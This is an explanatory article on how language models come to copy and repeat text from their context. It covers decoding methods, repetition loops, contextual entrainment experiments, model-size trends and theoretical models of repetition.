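# Context Copying and Repetition in Language Model Generation

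## How a language model chooses the next token, and what counts as copying

Context copying is a language model's reuse of words, phrases or styles from the text it is continuing. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents write by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. The existing text affects the probabilities, so a name, phrase or tone that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. Without this tendency, a model could not quote a contract accurately or pick up a new task from a few examples. But it can also make a model echo an irrelevant document or repeat one sentence until it reaches a length limit.

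### From scores to a token

Tokens are usually words or parts of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The context is the model's entire input when it chooses the next token: instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and its own output so far. The prompt is the part of the context that precedes the current output.

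At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

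The model adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the whole computation again. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the most likely token after "So long and thanks for" is "all", with probability 0.44, while "the" has probability 0.33. Once "all" is in the context, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model's own words thus affect its later predictions, much as the user's words do.

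A change in a token's logit is a steadier measure of copying than a change in its probability. Suppose the context ends "For breakfast she had toast with" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "butter" with a logit of 2, "jam" with 1.5 and "honey" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, so "honey" has a probability of 1/12.87, or 7.8%. Now suppose an earlier mention of honey in the context adds 3 to the token's logit. Its exponential rises from 1 to about 20, while the other two don't change. The odds of "honey", meaning its probability divided by that of everything else, rise about twentyfold, and they would do so whatever the other logits were. Its probability rises only about eightfold, to 62.9%, because a probability can't exceed 1.

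| Token | No mention, T = 1 | After the mention, T = 1 | After the mention, T = 0.5 | After the mention, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 57.4% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| jam | 34.8% | 14.0% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| honey | 7.8% | 62.9% | 84.4% | 48.1% |

Temperature divides every logit, including the part that came from the earlier mention. At T = 0.5, the boost of 3 becomes 6 and multiplies the odds of "honey" by about 400; at T = 2, it becomes 1.5 and multiplies them by about 4.5. Low temperature favours the tokens with the highest logits, whether or not they are copied. If the mention had added only 1, "honey" would still trail the other two tokens, and lowering the temperature would make it even less likely. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it always picks the token with the highest logit, so the boost of 3 switches its choice from "butter" to "honey" every time.

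The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) counts temperature sampling among the most commonly used decoding strategies, but users can't always control the temperature. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sets.

### Where a logit comes from

Almost all the models in this field are transformers. For every position in the context, a transformer holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out representing the token at that position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to a draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer, and each of these computes something from the vector and adds the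 result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the resulting scores are the logits.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a weight for each earlier position, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the operation determining where a head reads from is separable from the one determining what it writes. A feed-forward layer transforms the information at a single position. An earlier "honey" can therefore affect the choice of the next token only if some head carries information from its position to a later one, though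 feed-forward layers may afterwards strengthen or weaken the effect.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's logit is close to a sum of contributions from individual components, though a rescaling step just before the logits slightly complicates the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues used this to analyze toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. They found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. The same decomposition applies algebraically to large models, but finding out whether those models also contain induction heads requires experiments on them.

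### Four kinds of copying

Researchers use "copying" for several things that need different measurements. The simplest is the reuse of a single token, as with "honey", where a word from the context becomes more probable even if nothing around it matches. The output may not show this, since a token's probability can rise from 0.1% to 2% without the token ever appearing.

Verbatim continuation is copying over a longer stretch of text. The last few words of the output match part of a passage in the context, which makes the passage's next word likely, and the output then repeats the passage word for word. For example, a model that has a lease in its context and writes "The tenant shall" may well finish the clause exactly as the lease does. One can measure this copying by counting how many short strings of tokens in the output also occur in the prompt.

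Such a count is useless for detecting imitation of style, because a model can imitate style without repeating particular words. Its output can match the context's formality, sentence length, and use of emoji and bullet points.

In a loop, the model copies its own recent output, repeating the same passage many times. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models shrunk by removing weights, describes a loop as a short string of tokens that makes up a large fraction of the output. Loops can also vary in wording. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) documents one symbol repeated up to the length limit, a final answer announced repeatedly, and a sentence reworded each time it returns, which a search for exact repeats would miss.

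These kinds of copying have no sharp boundaries. Reusing a word can lead the model to copy verbatim the text that followed it earlier, and if the model copies the sentence it has just finished, that copy is the second pass through a loop.

Users ask for much of the copying that models do. Someone who requests a quotation wants the source's exact words, and a programmer who asks for one changed line in a 300-line file wants the other 299 left as they were. Learning from examples also depends on copying. When a prompt contains a few solved problems, a model often does better on the next one, with no change to its weights. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. They also say that the examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer, that examples with wrong answers can still improve results, and that too many examples seem to make the model follow their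 exact content too closely.

One of their sample prompts shows where helpful copying ends. It contains two solved multiple-choice questions about computer science, followed by a third to solve. Both solved questions end in "Answer: C", but the right answer to the third is B. A good response copies the layout and the one-letter answer format, but not the letter C. The output alone doesn't show which copying is helpful, so whether a model copied too much always depends on what the user wanted. For example, copying ten words from a report is correct in a quotation but wrong in a summary meant to be in fresh words.

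### The discovery that the most probable text loops

One way to generate text is to look for the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Checking every continuation is infeasible, since Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens. Greedy decoding instead picks the most probable token at each step, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not necessarily maximise the probability of the whole sequence. Beam search considers more possibilities by keeping several of the most probable partial continuations at each step.

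Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested these methods in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents (up to 40 tokens each) and had it write 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens under each decoding rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. They also computed perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 12 corresponds roughly to guessing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

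| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams loop less mainly because they produce shorter texts, so beam search's advantage over greedy decoding is smaller here than it seems.

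The perplexities suggest that a better search would not have found text that was both more probable and more human. Human writing was far less probable per token than the text beam search had already found, so a more thorough search would have moved further away from it. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of randomly sampled words. They conjectured that people avoid saying the obvious, and that larger models with the same word-by-word training objective were therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts the explanations into two groups, those based on repetition in the training text and those based on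 the trained network.

Plain sampling at T = 1 rarely looped, but it produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* supposes that this share is 3% at each step. A text of 500 tokens is then practically certain to include at least one of these tokens, and the model conditions everything after it on the mistake. Lowering the temperature makes such tokens rarer but doesn't exclude them.

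Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which excludes low-probability tokens. The decoder ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are, whereas the older top-k rule always keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as 40. With p = 0.95, GPT-2 came close to human text in both columns of the table. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why rules that drop tokens below a probability threshold work well: they can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero chance of occurring in true text.

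That guarantee covers nonsense but not repetition, because truncation never removes a token that copying has put at the top of the ranking. In the breakfast example, after the mention of honey, p = 0.8 discards "jam" and raises the probability of "honey" from 62.9% to 73.1%. At p = 0.6 only "honey" remains, so decoding becomes greedy. Holtzman and colleagues likewise found that every sampling method they tried grew repetitive when its settings were too restrictive.

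### Repetition in recent models

Later models still loop, even with nucleus sampling. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The prompts were short and had no topic ("Actually," or "Let's break this down."). They left out the chat template, the hidden markup that identifies a prompt as a user's message, and sampled at T = 1 and p = 0.9 for up to 4,096 tokens. They called text degenerate when a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

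By that definition, 6.8% of outputs contained degenerate text, ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the repetitions continued to the token limit. The repeated phrases averaged 186 characters, so they were mostly full sentences or longer. GPT-OSS, however, produced many short formatting fragments, such as empty code blocks. Llama sometimes repeated invitations to follow a social media account, and Qwen and GPT-OSS often repeated polite chatbot closings such as "let me know" and "feel free to".

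These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. With the chat template in place, the models usually answered the same sort of prompt with a short question about what the user had in mind, which leaves little room for a loop. The 6.8% also can't be compared directly with the 0.36% that GPT-2 scored under nucleus sampling, because the definitions of repetition and the text lengths differ. Length probably matters a good deal. DeepSeek's repetitions began earliest, on average about 3,000 characters in, and those of Qwen and GPT-OSS began after more than 6,000. The GPT-2 passages stopped at 200 tokens, or roughly 800 characters of English.

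## Experiments that place text in the prompt and measure its probability

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. If a model writes "honey" twice, the first "honey" may have caused the second, or the topic may have made both likely. To separate these explanations, researchers put a word or sentence of their choice into the prompt and compare the probability that the model will produce it again with its probability when the prompt lacks it. A single pass over each prompt gives these probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

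### Repeating a sentence by hand

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Break the Loop* that only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words, repeat the sentence just before them. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on this collection, and under greedy decoding it repeated whole sentences far more often. When continuing an article about a lunar crater, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

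To study how repetition loops build up, researchers pasted up to 100 further copies of a sentence into the context and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. Their example compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles outside the training data, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of randomly drawn tokens.

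A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. With more copies, the average probability rose further and then levelled off. So did the share of tokens that were both more probable than in the first copy and the model's top choice, which are the tokens that greedy decoding would reproduce. Xu and colleagues use the term self-reinforcement to mean that the more often the context repeats a sentence, the more probable another repeat becomes. This also happened with random strings, so the sentence doesn't have to make sense.

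Sentences with a higher initial probability gained probability faster when repeated and levelled off higher. In the appendix to *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so readily, since it tends to produce high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most. They suggest that sampling reduces looping because its sentences start out less probable and a randomly drawn token can break the pattern before it strengthens.

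These curves describe an artificial situation, in which the prompt contains 100 copies of a sentence. Xu and colleagues chose it partly because natural loops are hard to measure. Many outputs never loop, and those that do often change a word or insert a stray symbol between passes, so the passes can't be compared token by token. They also examined the South Crater loop, which the model had produced by itself, and found that the probability of "located" rose in the same way. One loop is limited evidence, but the result agrees with what Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. The model was also small and trained only on Wikipedia, so the height of its curves is weak evidence about current chatbots.

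To reduce repetition, DITTO trains the model further on a mix of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that is smallest when each token's probability halves from one copy to the next. Under greedy decoding, this cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text. Perplexity also fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3.

People rarely repeat sentences, but they often repeat words. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to occur again. A model that makes a word more probable after it appears is therefore imitating its training text quite accurately, at least on average. This becomes a problem when the word has no bearing on what comes next.

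### A single mention

In the experiments with repeated sentences, the words just before the measured token always matched an earlier passage. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Llama See, Llama Do* that even without such a match, a token becomes more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the context. They named this effect contextual entrainment.

Their prompts consist of a short context followed by an unfinished statement of fact, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The facts come from 15 relations in an existing dataset, among them countries and their capitals, products and their makers, and fruits and their colours. Each context plants a token that is wrong as an answer:

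- A related context is a true fact of the same kind, such as "On the inside, bananas are white", which plants "white".
- An irrelevant context is a true fact of another kind, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".
- A random context is a single token, such as "Promotion", drawn from a collection of American English texts.
- A counterfactual context is a false statement about a different subject, such as "On the inside, bananas are green".

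Niu and colleagues recorded the logit and probability of the planted token and the right answer, with and without the context. They used up to 100,000 combinations per relation and tested five models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

The planted token gained in every model and with every kind of context. It typically started at a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% and rose 10- to 100-fold. These are the averages for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

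| Context | Planted token, logit | Planted token, probability | Right answer, logit | Right answer, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | +4.08 | 0.48% → 3% | +0.75 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.23 | 38% → 35% |
| Random token | +4.01 | 0.034% → 0.35% | −1.17 | 38% → 34% |

The random tokens give the clearest evidence, because "Promotion" has nothing to do with mangoes and no sentence surrounds it. A word that the prompt mentions only to forbid presumably gets a similar boost in probability. Related facts are harder to interpret, because a sentence about white bananas puts "white" in the prompt but also indicates that the answer should be a colour, which would favour "orange" too.

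This second effect can outweigh the harm. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B ranked "love" and "football" among its top continuations. When the prompt began with a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, the top continuations became "Spanish" and related tokens. Across the questions about national languages, a related fact raised the average probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%. An irrelevant fact raised it just as much, while a random token lowered it from 22% to 18%. Apparently any plain statement of fact made the model more likely to complete the next sentence as a statement of fact too. For most other relations, though, the irrelevant facts made the right answer somewhat less probable.

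Counterfactual contexts boosted the planted token more than true ones did. In one example, the context falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany, and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" rose to fourth place among all tokens, and "Berlin" came second even though it never appeared in the prompt. The context had therefore also promoted a related word, which copying alone can't do. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment occurs regardless of the context's meaning, but that the meaning affects how strong it is. They also traced entrainment to a small share of the attention heads.

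All these prompts are one or two sentences long, and the planted word is always wrong by design. Documents that an application retrieves to help answer a question are usually on topic and often contain the right answer. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often real documents mislead a model. Niu and colleagues left out the standard question-answering datasets because those are hard to control, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

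### Why the top choice often stays the same

A hundredfold rise in a token's probability often leaves the output unchanged. At very low probabilities, a token's odds almost equal its probability, so a tenfold rise corresponds to adding ln 10, or about 2.3, to its logit while the other logits stay fixed. A hundredfold rise corresponds to adding ln 100, or about 4.6. In the breakfast example, adding 3 to the logit of "honey" made it the most likely token, but its logit had been only 2 below that of "butter".

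Suppose instead that the right answer has a probability of 40% and the planted token 0.01%. A hundredfold rise takes the planted token to 1% and the right answer to 39.6%. The planted token would have to gain by a factor of 4,000, a logit increase of about 8.3, to become as likely as the right answer. Greedy decoding gives the same answer as before, and sampling at T = 1 picks the planted token about one time in a hundred.

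The questions about capital cities followed this pattern. In Niu and colleagues' test set, a distracting context moved the planted token from an average rank of about 1,757 to about 38, while the right answer stayed in first place. The planted token is more likely to overtake the right answer when the right answer has only a small lead. On questions about which constellation a star belongs to, the right answer led the planted one by an average of 5.7 logits without context but only 0.9 after a related fact, so the planted answer probably scored higher in a fair number of cases.

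Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measure the right answer's lead by subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right one's. This difference is a cleaner measure than either logit alone because it removes any shift common to all logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 kinds of relation, always putting a true but irrelevant fact of the same kind first. The added fact contained the wrong answer and cut the right answer's lead by 3.86 logits on average, so the odds of the right answer against the wrong one fell about 47-fold.

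That average covers 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts. Zheng and Shi kept only prompts where the right answer started ahead and the context cut its lead by at least 0.5, so the typical effect must be smaller. The averages from Niu and colleagues, which involve no such selection, imply that related facts cut the lead by 3.3 in the same model.

### Whole sentences and free answers

A model that copies usually writes more than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to full sentences and to 26 models from seven families. In a typical prompt, the context is "Paris is part of France." and the question is "Which country is Tokyo in?" They calculated the probability the model assigned to the context sentence as a reply. Because probability falls with sentence length, they averaged the log probability over the tokens.

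Including the sentence in the context raised this average by 2.02 across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This made each token about 7.5 times as probable on average (geometric mean), so a six-token sentence would become about 180,000 times as probable. The sentence may still be very unlikely, because a statement about Paris is an odd reply to a question about Tokyo and starts from a tiny probability.

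Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely after the prompt made false statements about the subject of the question itself, such as "Tokyo is part of France." These statements clearly changed what the models wrote.

| Share of correct answers | No context | True fact about another subject | False statement about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
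| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |
| Average of six models | 74.1% | 55.9% | 46.5% |

Instruction tuning made the models much harder to distract. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B answered just as well after a true fact about another subject, so a higher probability for the context sentence does not necessarily lead to worse answers.

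The scores don't establish that copying caused all these errors. Liu and Chu checked whether an answer contained the right word, so a wrong answer wasn't necessarily copied from the context. A model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and then answers "France" may also be accepting what the prompt told it, which is the desired behavior in an application that answers from supplied documents. Liu and Chu also gave each model its own earlier answer as context. Copying that answer would have preserved the score, but the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 80.8% to 53.2%. Something besides copying must have lowered it, perhaps the unusual form of the prompt.

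Context also affected the opinions that models expressed. Liu and Chu placed a statement about one social or political question before a different question from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on attitudes. When a model had leaned towards opposing a proposition without context, it still leaned that way 54.9% of the time, on average, after a supportive statement on the other topic, and 63.6% of the time after an opposing one. The difference suggests that the models adopted some of the context's stance, though their answers were evidently unstable in both cases.

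### The effect of model size

Liu and Chu report that sentence-level entrainment weakens as models grow, based on 20 of their models in the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The decline is modest. For opinion statements, the average gain per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest they tested (32 billion), or from about a 50-fold increase in probability to about a 28-fold increase. For false statements of fact, the gain instead rose slightly with size.

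At the same time, the larger models gave a bigger probability boost to sentences that resembled the context in topic or form but did not appear in it. Liu and Chu suggest that small models respond more to the exact words and large ones more to subject and style. If so, a test that measures only repeated words will underestimate how much the context affects a large model.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found opposite trends for different kinds of context. They measured single tokens, as Niu and colleagues had, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted token's logit rose by these amounts:

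| Context | Smallest model (111 million) | Largest model (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | +9.69 | +2.30 |
| Related fact | +7.06 | +3.90 |
| Random token | +0.82 | +1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues saw the same split in Pythia, another family of open models. They interpret it as the result of two abilities that improve with model size: picking up patterns from the context and rejecting content that conflicts with what the model learned in training. A random token contains no claim for a model to reject, so only the pattern matching affects it. Results from Niu and colleagues are consistent with this interpretation, since a random token gained 1.89 logits in the 7-billion-parameter base Llama-2 model and 3.91 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

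The false contexts explain part of the steep fall in the top row. Kukreja and colleagues used a false answer to the same question they asked, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". The last five words repeat the context exactly, so a model that only continues the earlier passage will also write "Munich". Niu and colleagues used false statements about a different subject, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. Liu and Chu measured the probability of repeating an entire false sentence after a question, which may be why their trend for false statements goes in the opposite direction.

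Entrainment by meaningful text thus seems to weaken somewhat as models get larger, though this is disputed for false statements. The evidence suggests that random tokens have a stronger effect in larger models, but it comes from older models with at most 13 billion parameters.

### When more repeats have less effect

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) found that whether an extra copy of a text makes it more probable depends on where one measures the probability. Self-reinforcement suggests that each extra copy should raise the probability, at least until it levels off. Wang's prompts contain up to 30 copies of a common noun, such as "river". Wang measured the probability of "river" directly after the last copy, and also after a full stop and a new opening such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

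Directly after the copies, the noun became more probable with each addition and levelled off at about 20 copies. Wang tested this position in three models. After the new opening, which Wang tested in 13 models, the probability usually rose at first and then fell. The averages for five of them, with the opening quoted above, show how much the models differ:

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability after 30 copies |
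|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 66.8% | 37.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

(ModernBERT fills in a blank instead of predicting the next token, so its probabilities aren't directly comparable with the others.)

The noun was still far more probable after 30 copies than after none. In the four models Wang tested without copies, its probability was about 0.1% or less. It stayed that low when the prompt instead contained 30 random nouns or 30 copies of "table", and rose only to between 1% and 3% with 30 words of related meaning. The large increase therefore depended mostly on the exact word, and the extra copies reversed only part of it.

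These results are compatible with self-reinforcement because the two measurements concern different situations. Xu and colleagues measured probability inside the next copy of a sentence, where the preceding words match the earlier copies. The closest equivalent in Wang's experiment is the position directly after the repeated nouns, where the probability also rose and levelled off. After "The word I keep thinking about is", the preceding words match nothing in the repeated block, so the model has no pattern to continue and must pick the noun out of the earlier text. A direct test would repeat whole sentences and measure both positions in the same model.

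The difference may also help explain how a model gets out of a loop. While the model keeps writing the same sentence, each repetition makes the next more likely. If a randomly sampled token starts a different sentence, the earlier copies still raise the probability of the old words, but thirty copies may raise it less than three would.

Wang's data are weaker evidence of a general decline than the headline result suggests. For each noun, Wang calculated how far the probability after 30 copies fell below its highest value at any number of copies, including 30. That figure can never be negative, so random variation alone would make its average positive, and a positive average in all 13 models is weak evidence of a decline. The average curves are more informative. With the opening quoted above, 12 of the 13 peaked before 30 copies. But across all five openings Wang tried, the average was highest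 at 30 copies in at least 15 of the 65 combinations of model and opening. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, peaked at 5 copies with "The word I keep thinking about is" and at 30 with each of the other four.

Wang also considered whether the openings suited a new word better than a much-repeated one. To test this, Wang gave four of the models openings that the repeated noun would correctly complete, such as "The word repeated above is". In all four, the average probability still peaked before 30 copies.

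## What theory and training data say about why models copy too much

The prompt experiments show that a model is more likely to generate text that already appears in its context, but not why training produces models that behave this way. Copying may simply be a good way to predict text, and become a problem only when a model generates text.

### Copying as good prediction

Real text repeats word sequences as well as single words. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues went through 41.7 billion tokens of training text and marked each one that completed a two-token sequence already present in the same context window, such as the second half of a surname on its second appearance. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total. Long repeats are also more common than chance would produce. The longest repeat in a text grows with the logarithm of the text's length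 if each symbol is drawn independently, but it grows faster in natural language, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, examined 300 cases of repeated word pairs in Wikipedia articles. Nearly half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter related to the article's theme, and the rest were stock expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from GPT-2, the probability it gave the theme words dropped noticeably, but the probability of the others hardly changed. Copying therefore helps most with the names and terms that an article keeps using.

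Whole sentences are different, since prose almost never repeats one immediately. But forms, logs and other templates do so constantly, and an ideal predictor has to allow for both. Suppose that 99.9% of documents are prose, where a sentence recurs at once with probability 0.0002, and 0.1% are templates, where it recurs with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented, although 0.0002 matches the rate that Xu and colleagues counted in Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule, after k repeats in a row:

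P(template) = 0.001 × 0.9ᵏ / (0.001 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.999 × 0.0002ᵏ)

P(another repeat) = 0.9 × P(template) + 0.0002 × P(prose)

| Repeats so far | Probability that the document is a template | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 99.995% | 0.90 |

The last column rises steeply and then levels off, much like the self-reinforcement curves, even though nothing is wrong with the predictor. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the sentence, which may be why self-reinforcement also occurs with strings of random tokens. The resemblance doesn't prove that a trained network computes anything like Bayes' rule.

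### The model's own output as evidence

But a model computes next-token probabilities the same way whether the context was written by a person or by the model itself. If the model repeats a sentence by chance, that repeat counts as evidence that the document is a template. A person who accidentally repeats a sentence in an essay knows that it is still an essay, so the chance of another repeat stays at 0.0002. For the predictor in the example, the chance is about 3,700 times higher.

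*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this error as a delusion, in which a system mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a stock trader who buys when private information suggests the price will rise. A model trained on the trader's record without the private information learns that profits follow purchases. When the model generates a purchase itself, it still predicts a profit, even though the purchase wasn't based on any private information.

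Treating its own output as evidence doesn't by itself make a model produce loops more often than they occur in its training text. If the model's probabilities are exactly right and the decoder samples at T = 1, the outputs have the same distribution as the training documents, and one in a thousand is a template. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, plain sampling from GPT-2 at T = 1 produced repetitive passages about as rarely as human writers did. Similarly, *Shaking the foundations* concludes that no delusion arises unless hidden information influenced the original actions. For a chatbot, the user's wish for an essay can be such information if the prompt conveys it only partly.

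The decoder matters at least as much. A repeat with only a 0.1% chance may still be the most probable single sentence, because the other 99.9% is spread over an enormous number of different sentences. At a perplexity of 12, roughly that of human text under GPT-2, a particular ten-token sentence has a probability of about one in 60 billion. A search for the most probable text would then choose the repeat, and the probability of the next repeat would rise to 0.74. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it may miss the repeat at first.

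A model's earlier mistakes can lead to further mistakes in the same way, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer on a multi-step task when its context contained only the most recent turns. This is indirect evidence, since a shorter context might also help for other reasons. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes self-conditioning as independent of model size, and adds that it disappears when the models reason at length before they answer.

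### Loops in a chain of single words

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause of repetition in how words follow one another. They replaced the language model with a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The entry in row i and column j of a matrix B is the probability that word j follows word i. If n is the size of the vocabulary and ζ is the share of entries in B that are nonzero, each word has on average ζn possible successors.

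The diagonal of Bᵏ gives each word's chance of returning to itself after k steps. Text becomes repetitive when the chain goes round the same loop twice, which takes 2k steps. Fu and colleagues average over the possible paths and add up all loop lengths to get what they call the average repetition probability:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Despite its name, R is a score and can exceed 1. Greedy decoding leaves each word with a single successor, so ζn = 1 and R can become infinite. For less extreme cases, Fu and colleagues derive upper bounds, one of which is:

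R ≤ ‖B²‖* / minᵢ ½[(ζn − outᵢ) + (ζn − inᵢ)]

The numerator, the sum of the singular values of B², measures the matrix's overall size. In the denominator, outᵢ is the probability that a text is still running two steps after word i, and inᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of reaching word i in two steps from each word in the vocabulary. If many words lead to the same word, its inᵢ is large, the denominator shrinks and the bound rises. Fu and colleagues conclude that these "high inflow" words cause repetition because the chain returns to them so easily. But a high upper bound allows a high R without implying one, and this version of the bound also requires the diagonal entries of ζnI − B² to outweigh the others.

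To extend the result to real models, Fu and colleagues assume that the matrix at each step equals B plus small random deviations, which are independent, average zero and have a variance below 1/n. They prove that R then probably stays close to its value in the Markov chain. Transformers violate this assumption when text repeats, because a repeated sentence raises the probability of its own words at one step after another, so the deviations are correlated and don't average zero. In a Markov chain, the chance of repeating a loop is the same after one pass as after fifty, so it can't model self-reinforcement. The proof also requires more than four possible successors per word, and greedy decoding allows only one.

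Fu and colleagues' remedy, rebalanced encoding, merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. On Wikipedia text, its repetition score was 0.156, better than 0.195 for nucleus sampling and 0.733 for greedy decoding, and human raters slightly preferred its output. But the sample they print still contains almost the same sentence about a battalion four times, mostly with a different month.

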